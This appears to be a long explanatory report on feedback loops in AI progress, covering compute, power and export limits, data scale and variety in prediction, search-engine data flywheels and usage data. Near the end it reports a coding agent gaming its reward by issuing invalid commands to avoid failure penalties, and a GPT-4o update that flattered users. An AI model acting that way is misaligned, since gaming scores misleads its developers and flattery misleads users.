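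New software can go into use soon after testing, but a better circuit has to wait for the next chip. OpenAI began using GPT-4o to help design the Jalapeño chip in early 2025 and planned to first deploy the chip at the end of 2026, almost two years later. By then its newest model was GPT-6.2. OpenAI counts nine months from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, while Jon Peddie Research gives about 16 months, possibly from an earlier starting point. AMD has included some of the models' changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and is keeping others for future versions.

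Jalapeño can't complete the feedback loop alone, because OpenAI designed it to run finished models, not to train new ones. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers for training. The chip can still help indirectly by freeing up hardware suitable for training.

### Power, construction and trade limits

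Money turns into computing power only after a delay. A new data centre typically takes a year or two to build, and a new chip factory takes longer. AMD and OpenAI, for example, announced a six-gigawatt deployment in October 2025 and expected to start its first phase in the second half of 2026. Suppose each round of investment triples a company's compute. Compute then grows threefold a year if a round takes one year, but only 1.7-fold a year if it takes two. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Edelman and Ho argued that compute growth will slow because lead times are getting longer.

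Companies that need computing power quickly pay more for it. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost it much more than its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts this short-term spending at $5 billion. Anthropic is building dedicated infrastructure to replace this capacity, but until it is ready, the company is spending part of its revenue on getting compute sooner instead of on more chips.

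A shortage of compute also limits revenue, because a company needs chips to serve its customers. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd thought this could not last, partly because there was not enough compute.

Electricity is another bottleneck. When a site can't get more power, its owner can add computing only by installing chips that do more work per watt. Jon Peddie Research says power considerations drove every design decision for the Jalapeño chip. In SemiAnalysis's tests, Jalapeño did more work per watt than chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google in nearly every case.

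Local opposition can stop a data centre project, just as high server prices can. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition in the United States, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025.

Export controls can stop a country's AI developers from buying more computing power even if they earn more. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, the owners of such data centres have needed licences for the chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

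### Can spending outgrow the economy?

Spending on AI chips can't double every year for long. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year. Six more doublings would take them to about $28 trillion, close to the current annual output of the US economy. Investors would probably stop financing such growth well before then, unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

That exception is the main argument against a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute. This loop lifts the limit only if AI raises output across the economy, which is harder than raising AI companies' revenue. A customer who moves a budget from other software to a chatbot increases an AI company's sales without necessarily producing more. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that power, capital or economic growth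 may constrain future compute.

If spending levelled off, compute would keep growing as chips improved, but more slowly. The price of computation is falling by about a third a year, so a constant budget buys about 1.5 times as much each year.

### How slower compute growth would delay capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the capability of AI agents. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if a model can complete it at a given success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially over roughly the same period.

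Their model connects the two trends in two steps. First, a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more training compute. Second, algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. Slower compute growth therefore does damage twice, once through smaller training runs and again through fewer experiments. In the long run:

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

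Here growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so quadrupling counts as twice as much growth as doubling. The elasticity of time horizon to training compute is e, and the elasticity of algorithmic efficiency to experimental compute is r. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r. If both kinds of compute grow equally fast, these values give:

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of time horizon | Time horizon doubles every |
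|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 1.5-fold (constant spending, cheaper chips) | 1.4-fold | 23 months |

To check the first step, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay almost the same. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose in nearly a straight line as compute increased by about four orders of magnitude. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers do not treat the test as decisive because it covered only two families.

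The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. A model's time horizon can differ greatly between the two success rates. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%.

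The delays get longer if each increase in compute helps less than the last, and the largest Llama and Qwen models show slight signs of this. With such diminishing returns, the forecast delay for one-week tasks at a 50% success rate grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

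The dates depend heavily on OpenAI's spending projection, which is now more than a year old. Commitments as large as Anthropic's could postpone the slowdown, and OpenAI's trouble raising money could bring it forward. The dates also depend on the model's assumption that compute, not labour, limits research into algorithms. If AI researchers could find better algorithms without more compute for experiments, capabilities could keep improving quickly even as spending on chips levelled off.

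## Does more data still improve predictions, and which kind of data helps most?

More records still improve some predictions, especially those that use detailed data on people's behavior, such as which shops they pay. In many other tasks, extra records soon add little, and a new kind of information about each case helps more. In a Dutch contest to predict births, the best model trained on about a thousand people's survey answers did at least as well as the best model trained on government records of four million people. However, extra variables and fresh data also bring risks, because a model may learn chance patterns or patterns that later stop holding.

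### From big data to rich, wide and dynamic data

In the early 2010s, the usual advice was to collect more records. *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, a summary of an MIT conference, reports that for Google researchers working on language, ten times as much data improved results on some important tasks more than better modelling methods did.

In 2001 the analyst Doug Laney described data by its volume (how much there is), but also by its velocity (how fast it arrives) and variety (how many forms it takes). The research and consulting firm Gartner (2021) predicted that 70% of organisations would shift their focus from big data to "small and wide data" by 2025. It used "small data" to mean methods that need fewer records, and "wide data" to mean linking many sources and formats, including tables, text, images, sound and smell. Gartner gave no measure of this shift in its announcement,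 so it is hard to tell whether the prediction came true.

People use the words "wide", "rich" and "dynamic" loosely. To a statistician, a table is wide if it has many columns, even if they all come from one questionnaire. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) uses "wide" this way for a survey and calls population registers "long". In the broadest common usage, wide data have many variables for each case, often joined from several sources. Rich data contain a lot of information in each record, for example through text, images or reliable labels. Dynamic data arrive continuously, so developers can keep updating a model. A single dataset, such as a bank's payment records, can be wide, rich and dynamic.

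### What extra records and extra variables change

Suppose an ice-cream seller's daily sales average 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 50. If the seller forecasts tomorrow's sales by averaging the past n days, the expected squared error is 2,500 × (1 + 1/n). The 1/n part is sampling error, because n days give only an estimate of the true average. More days of records reduce the sampling error, but the expected squared error stays above 2,500.

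Now suppose that half the days are hot, with average sales of 130, and half are cold, with average sales of 70. Temperature accounts for 30², or 900, of the 2,500. If the seller keeps a separate average for each kind of day, the expected squared error is about 1,600 × (1 + 2/n), since each average uses only half the days. Taking square roots gives the typical error:

| Days of records | Typical error without temperature | Typical error with temperature |
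|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Ten days of records with temperature are more useful than 10,000 days without it. The floor of a learning curve therefore depends on which variables the model has, and error that is irreducible with one set may be reducible with another. Adding a variable can increase the sampling error, as in the change from 1/n to 2/n, but it can't raise the floor, because a model with enough data could learn to ignore the variable.

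Rich data can lower the floor in the same way. A customer's written complaint may give a reason for leaving that a count of complaints would miss. Dynamic data help in a different way, by capturing changes over time. If hot-day sales rise from 130 to 160, only recent records will show the increase.

### Detailed records of behaviour

The best-known evidence that predictions keep improving with more records comes from a 2013 study by Junqué de Fortuny, Martens and Provost. They tested nine prediction tasks on data ranging from book reviews to bank transactions, according to NYU Stern's *In predictive modeling, bigger is better*. The largest dataset covered 8.4 million people and 20 million possible actions. Accuracy was still rising at very large scale. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, advises companies with such data to gather more cases and more variables.

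These data are sparse, meaning most entries in the table are empty. Quartz's *Why the only thing better than big data is bigger data* gives the example of Netflix ratings. Each viewer has rated only a few of the films, so Netflix doesn't know their opinion of the rest.

Predictions keep improving with more data partly because the data is sparse. If one customer in 10,000 pays a certain fishing shop, a bank with 100,000 customers has ten examples for learning what such a payment indicates, while a bank with ten million has a thousand. New customers also pay shops that were not in the data before, so adding records also adds variables.

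In a talk transcribed in GoTranscript's *Exploring the Impact of Big Data on Predictive Analytics and Decision Making* (2024), Provost compared two kinds of data for predicting which customers of a large bank would respond to an offer for a savings product. The bank's experienced modelling team used two to three hundred variables, such as customers' background, location and history with the bank. Accuracy with these variables levelled off early as the number of customers in the training data grew towards a million. When the researchers instead used customers' payments to more than three million merchants, accuracy kept rising until they ran out of customers. The result was the same for a pension product. Since the bank and the task were the same for both kinds of data, the difference in accuracy probably came from the data.

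*A Benchmarking Study of Classification Techniques for Behavioral Data* (De Cnudde, Martens and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to 41 datasets and 11 methods. Most of the learning curves were still rising, whether the researchers added people or variables. Some got steeper, so a company that tests a small sample first may underestimate how well its full dataset would predict outcomes. The main exception was data whose outcome was easy to predict and not rare. On data from a dating site, less than 1% of the records gave almost the same accuracy as all of them.

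More detail about each action did not always help. Five of the methods predicted better when the data recorded only whether a person had done something, not how often or how strongly.

Behavioural data can also fail to improve predictions if a company already has the right variable. In *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics* (2021), Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues tried to predict whether 521 Danish engineering students would get low, medium or high grades. They had two years of data on the students' class attendance, phone use in class, time on campus, social contacts and personality. They also had official records of earlier grades and family background. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions across the three groups, so random guessing scores 33%. Predictions from the behavioural and personality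 data scored 43%, and predictions from the official records scored 58%. Combining the two was no better than using the official records alone.

This result doesn't contradict the bank study. The Danish researchers reduced each student's behaviour to a few summaries, such as average attendance, and De Cnudde and colleagues cite several studies in which such summaries predicted worse than the individual actions. But with only 521 students, a model could hardly have learned from millions of separate actions. The bank also had no equivalent of past grades for a product that a customer had never bought.

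More records can occasionally make a prediction worse. Yan, Mohr and Viering built a large database of learning curves and found that about 15% were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose at some point as the data grew or that improvement did not slow down in the usual way.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

A retailer can get more sales data by selling more products or by selling the same products for longer. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, using Amazon's sales data. Forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew longer, but adding more products made almost no difference.

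Statistical theory had suggested some gain from both, with relative error shrinking in line with 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods a product has been on sale. If we ignore the constants that a real formula would need, a retailer with 10,000 products and 100 weeks of history would have an error of 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. Four times as many products would cut this to 0.105, while four times as many weeks would cut it to 0.06. Even in theory, a company as large as Amazon has little to gain from more products.

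This affects how fast any data loop can run, because a retailer with enough money can add thousands of products in a month but needs two more years to turn a two-year sales history into a four-year one. The study does not show how much Amazon would gain from new variables, because it varied only the number of products and the length of their histories.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The PreFer challenge compared a small dataset that had many variables per person with a very large dataset. Researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 147 researchers, whose methods ranged from simple regressions to a language model.

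The survey covered health, values, personality, relationships and plans for children. The registers covered taxes, work, education, housing, family and social networks for the whole population. The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted) and equals 1 for a perfect model.

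| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| Recall | 66% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a basic demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The gap of 0.17 exaggerates the survey's advantage. Births were more common in the survey sample (22%) than in the registers (15%), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After the researchers corrected for this, the survey model scored 0.63, and the margin of error included the register model's 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the register model's predictions had larger squared errors.

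Much of the survey's advantage came from asking whether and when people intended to have children, information that tax and housing records don't contain. A model that used only these intentions scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted models beat it. When the researchers removed the intentions from two strong models, performance dropped substantially, so the other variables could not replace them.

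The number of records mattered less. The best register model scored 0.50 when the researchers trained it on as few people as the survey had, and 0.59 with about 4,000 times as many. Most of that gain came from the first 100,000 people. The survey model also improved little after about 1,000 people, but the researchers could train it on at most 1,688, so this is weak evidence about how well a model trained on a survey of 100,000 people could predict.

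Adding the register model's predicted probability of a birth to the survey model as a variable raised the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 in a test on people with both kinds of data. Further experiments suggested that the gain came partly from the registers' extra variables and partly from the registers' size.

To estimate how much of the remaining error was due to chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and luck in conceiving, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. On a sample like the survey, a model given the first three variables would score at most 0.86 if contraceptive failure caused 17% of births, and 0.94 if it caused 1%. The true limit is probably lower, because the simulation leaves out chance events such as losing a job or meeting a partner. The gap between 0.76 and this limit still leaves some room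 for improvement from variables that the contest lacked, such as health records. The American Fragile Families Challenge ran into similar difficulties in forecasting other life outcomes.

### The costs of extra variables

The more variables a developer tries, the more of them will match the outcome by chance. Suppose a table has 50 records and 10,000 columns of random numbers. The column that best matches the outcome will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with it, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. That column looks like a useful predictor but will fail on new cases. With 5,000 records, the strongest correlation produced by chance falls to about 0.06.

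A model that learns such coincidences is overfitting: it matches its training data well and new data badly. For a standard linear regression with normally distributed variables, the expected squared error on new cases is:

noise × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

Here n is the number of records, p is the number of variables and noise is the squared error that would remain if the model matched the true relation exactly. Adding 100 useless variables doubles the error with 200 records but raises it by only 1% with 10,000.

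The problem gets worse if variables matter in combination. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, and 30 have more than a billion, so most combinations will never appear in the data. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

Wide data therefore often improve predictions only when there are many records. *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions* tested this with data from users of digital mental health programmes. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

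| Variables | AUC with 100 users | AUC with 3,654 users |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questionnaire | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Extended questionnaire | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple behaviour data (7 variables) | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Extended behaviour data (129 variables) | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Extending the behaviour data added 0.01 with 100 users and 0.05 with 3,654. Having 36 times as many users barely improved predictions from the simple questionnaire but greatly improved those from the extended one. Adding records can therefore make extra variables more useful, and vice versa.

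Small samples also made the models look more accurate than they were. With 100 users, the best models had an AUC of 0.74 when checked within the training data, but 0.64 to 0.68 on separate test data.

Developers can limit overfitting by choosing a few promising variables or by regularisation, which penalises a model for giving variables large weights. Choosing variables helped most in the smaller mental health datasets, but in large behavioural datasets it often throws away useful information. Clark and Provost, in *Dimensionality Reduction in Predictive Modeling*, found that regularised models that kept all the original variables generally predicted best. De Cnudde and colleagues likewise got better results from a penalty that keeps many small weights than from one that sets most weights to zero.

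### Drift and Google Flu Trends

A model can also fail because the world has changed since its developers collected the data, a problem called drift. The inputs may change, as when a shop attracts younger customers, or the relation between inputs and outcome may change, as when the same customers start to shop online. Gartner said the Covid-19 pandemic quickly made historical data obsolete and broke many models that companies were using.

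Older data can make predictions worse when the quantity being predicted drifts. Suppose the ice-cream seller's expected sales now rise by one a day, while the daily variation stays at 50. An average of the last 17 days typically misses tomorrow's expected sales by about 15. An average of the last 100 days misses by about 51, because most of the records come from a time when sales were lower. Adding a trend to the model could correct for a steady rise, but not for a sudden, unforeseen change.

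Wang, Yao and Salhi found that about 20% of a large sample often gave better predictions than the full sample, in tasks such as forecasting the popularity of online posts and Bitcoin prices. One possible reason is drift, where the patterns in the data change over time.

The classic case is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported flu-like illness with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's model estimated current levels from people's searches, which were available almost immediately.

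Google's researchers searched 50 million common search terms for those that best matched the CDC's 1,152 past flu figures. With so many terms and so few figures, many terms could match by chance. The researchers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, for example, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues showed that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's.

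Lazer and colleagues gave two likely reasons. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. To improve its search engine, Google had also started suggesting related terms and possible diagnoses, which may have increased flu searches without any rise in illness. The researchers could not measure each effect, partly because Google had not published the search terms it used.

A much simpler forecast, which projected the CDC's delayed figures forward, had a mean absolute error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two gave an error of 0.232, about 25% lower than that of the CDC-based forecast alone. The search data contained useful, timely information, but the model needed regular correction against slower, more reliable data. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

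Dynamic data reduce the harm from drift only if developers also keep receiving the true outcomes. A shop learns its actual sales the next day and can correct its model quickly, but a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay a five-year loan may wait years to find out. Users can supply some of this feedback, for example by correcting the model's predictions.

### Models pretrained for tables and time series

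Until recently, a company that wanted to make predictions from a table or a sales history usually fitted a new model to its own data. It can now use a pretrained model instead, which needs fewer of the company's own examples because it has already learned from many other datasets.

Hollmann and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2025) trained TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, on roughly a hundred million artificial tables in which the outcome depended on the columns in many different ways. A user gives the model some rows with known outcomes and some without, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the best older methods that the researchers had tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, is designed for tables with up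 to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

Amazon's Chronos-2, released in October 2025, does the same for time series. It can forecast sales of a product that was not in its training data and take account of related products and planned promotions. Its developers reported better average results than other pretrained models on three collections of forecasting tests.

These models need less of the user's data because they have already learned which patterns are plausible. A model fitted from scratch has to learn from the user's records that sales often follow a weekly pattern, for example, whereas Chronos-2 was trained on many series with such patterns. Pretraining mainly reduces the error that comes from having too few records. It can't replace a variable missing from the user's data, such as the temperature in the ice-cream example.

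Pretraining also matters less when the user has plenty of records. In the PreFer challenge, one team turned people's life histories into text and continued training an existing language model on it (fine-tuning). This model scored 0.57 on the register data, while the winning model, a standard combination of decision trees, scored 0.59. With four million people to learn from, the language model gained no advantage from its earlier training, though the challenge did not test TabPFN or similar models.

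## Does using a model produce the data that improves it?

Using a model can produce data that improve it, but the best measurement of the full loop comes from web search and found it very weak. Extra clicks improve search results mainly for rare queries, and people seldom change search engines when results get better. Coding tools have made modest gains by learning from the suggestions programmers keep. Usage data can also make a model worse, because people's clicks and ratings depend partly on what the model showed them and on whether it pleased them.

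### The data flywheel

Companies often call this loop a data flywheel. Better predictions attract users, the users' behaviour supplies data, and the data improve the predictions. For this to work:

- Use must reveal whether the prediction was right.
- The developer must be able to train on that signal, which privacy rules, contracts or poor record-keeping can prevent.
- The new data must cover cases the model still gets wrong.
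- Better predictions must bring in more users, or more use by the same people.

Web search meets the first two conditions well. A search engine predicts which pages a person wants, and the person clicks on one. If most people who type a certain query skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third up. Researchers often measure the quality of results by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which people click on the top result.

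### Common and rare searches

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested the third condition with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same queries while varying only how much of its past click data it used, from 0.1% to 100%. If ten people had clicked on a page after a certain query, the engine counted five clicks at the 50% level, one at 10% and none at 1%. Assessors then rated the top five results for 493 queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

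| Queries by popularity | Average searches a week | Share of all searches | Effect of data beyond 20% of Cliqz's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Little or none |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Little or none |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Little or none |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving |

For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse, while Google's were only slightly worse than for popular ones. The experiment shows that at least part of this gap comes from data, though Google may also have a better algorithm for rare queries. The experiment may understate the effect of data, because Cliqz had already tuned its algorithm on the full data. It can't show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google given enough clicks. The company announced shortly afterwards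 that it was closing.

How rare a query is depends on the size of the search engine. A query that Cliqz received once a week would reach an engine with a thousand times as many users about a thousand times a week. Growth also brings queries that nobody has typed before, much as new bank customers pay shops that were not in the data, so a search engine never runs out of rare cases.

More data on each user also helps. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied searches on Yahoo and found that the engine learned more efficiently from other people's searches when it had more data on each person. For example, a click on a page about jaguars is more informative if the engine has data showing that the person usually reads about cars. They argue that studies that omit this effect may underestimate the advantage of having a lot of data.

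*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in China with a smaller search engine that used the market leader's data to suggest searches. When the researchers cut off that access for some users, the click-through rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

These studies cover the link from data to quality. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, also measured the link from quality to users. They recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, almost all of them on Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those chose to keep it afterwards. Many said Bing was better than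 they had expected.

The researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of its users. These users noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The data are consistent with a fall of up to nine points.

The researchers then used Bing's records to follow new queries as searches for them accumulated. Quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. By their fitted formula, each doubling adds around half a percentage point to the click-through rate, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 searches helps about as much as going from one to two. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found a gain of about two points between 300 and 1,900 searches, close to the 1.5 points the formula gives for that range.

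Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing access to Google's data would raise its click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Google's share of the US desktop search market would stay at 88.9%, because few people would notice the improvement and fewer would switch. In a simulated market where everyone paid attention and knew how good both engines were, Google's share fell to 75.7% without data sharing and 75.6% with it.

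Across the simulations, the data loop added only about 1% to any change in market share. If an advertising campaign won Bing ten percentage points, the extra data would add about 0.1 points more. This makes the data loop a tenth as strong as the money loop in the earlier made-up example, where a 1% gain in capability led to a further 0.1%.

The researchers call this part of their work speculative. They estimated the value of data from new queries only, and their estimate of how strongly people respond to quality is imprecise. Bing is also much larger than Cliqz was, so it has less to gain from more data. The weak effect of quality on user numbers may be specific to search, where Google is the default in most browsers. AI companies' customers seem more willing to switch. OpenAI's sales, for example, stalled after GPT-6.2 was poorly received.

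### Orders to share search data

Courts and regulators have nevertheless tried to open up Google's data. In August 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered the company to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data.

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the verdict but to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google had asked the court to overturn the verdict. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want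 DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google also complains that the government's proposals for carrying out Mehta's order go further than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The European Union issued its own order in July 2026. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that it covers rival search engines and AI chatbots that search the web. They would get new search data every day for five years, at prices based on Google's costs. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google failed to have more than 90% of unique queries removed from the data. Cliqz's results suggest that these queries were the most valuable part, since rare queries are the ones small search engines lack data on. They are also the hardest to make anonymous, because an unusual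 query can identify the person who typed it. Google cited privacy risks when it challenged the order in court in late September and asked for its suspension, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026).

### AI assistants and coding agents

A chatbot's users give less useful feedback than a search engine's. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't tell whether the answer is right, and may close the window either way. Developers can infer some satisfaction or dissatisfaction from the user's next message. In a September 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI and outside economists used a model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The study doesn't show that usage data caused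 the increase, since OpenAI also released better models in those months.

Some of the data from using a model is never used for training. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and said it would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years. The policy excluded business customers, so the company gained no training data from much of the professional work people do with its models.

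Coding gives a clearer signal, because a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and the resulting code either works or doesn't. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its scoring, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the probability of acceptance is p, a suggestion's expected score is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing it beats showing nothing only if p is above 25%.

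Cursor handled more than 400 million requests a day and could release a new version and collect data on it in about two hours. The model trained on this data made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to dismiss fewer bad ones. The model apparently improved more by learning when not to make a suggestion than by learning to write better code.

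In March 2026 Cursor reported similar training for its coding agent, Composer, which carries out longer tasks. Compared with the previous version's, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The agent also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the agent began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

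These gains are useful but small for a system with so much feedback. They are also in the signals that Cursor trained on, or in closely related ones, so they provide little evidence about whether usage data make a model more capable in general.

### When a model's labels become training data

A model's output can end up in its successor's training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photo-tagging software. Suppose a dataset contains photos of women who work in hospitals, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. To get the most tags right, a model should tag every one of them as a nurse. If people use it to tag as many new photos as the dataset already holds, and those photos are added to the dataset, the share tagged as nurses rises from 67% to 83% in the data used to train the next model.

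A model that tagged a random two-thirds of the photos as nurses would keep the share at 67%, but it would be right only 56% of the time instead of 67%, so preventing the bias lowers accuracy.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far such a bias can grow. If people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k, the bias stays below:

(m + k)/m × δ

δ is the largest possible difference between a model's bias and that of its training data. If the model labels half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if it labels 80%, the limit is 5δ. The limit holds only for training methods that keep the model's bias within δ of its training data's bias in every round.

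One test of this used images, half of which showed dogs. After dozens of rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In a harder task, the model described who was doing what in a picture. Women made up 70% of the people shown doing a group of activities, such as cooking, but the first model labelled about 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds that share was 97%, and it still reached 95% when people supplied half the new labels.

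In the dog experiment, overall accuracy improved as the bias grew, because the model had more data. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the loop was working. The experiments assumed that every label the model produced went back into the data. In practice, people correct some mistakes and don't post others. *Can models make their own training data?* is a separate question, because developers choose and filter those examples.

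### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the event it is about, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a bakery's customers want either 80 or 120 loaves a day, with equal probability. The baker bakes the forecast number of loaves and uses average past sales as the next forecast. If the forecast is 100, the bakery sells 80 loaves on quiet days and runs out after selling 100 on busy ones. Average sales are therefore 90, which becomes the new forecast.

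| Round | Forecast and loaves baked | Average recorded sales | Average recorded error | Average sales missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The forecast comes to match the shop's records perfectly, while the shop loses more and more customers. More data of the same kind would not help. The baker would have to note when the bread ran out, or sometimes bake too much on purpose to find out how much people want.

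Lenders have the same problem, because a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. So do search engines, because people tend to click on whatever comes first. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measures this effect with a browser extension that rearranges results on Google and Bing. Comparing clicks on different arrangements separates the effect of a page's position from that of its relevance.

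Acting on a prediction can instead make it wrong. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road and sends thousands of drivers down it, the road fills up.

### Approval and flattery

If developers reward a model for winning users' approval, it may learn to please them even when that makes its answers less accurate. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and encouraging people to act on anger or impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

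OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model. It later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

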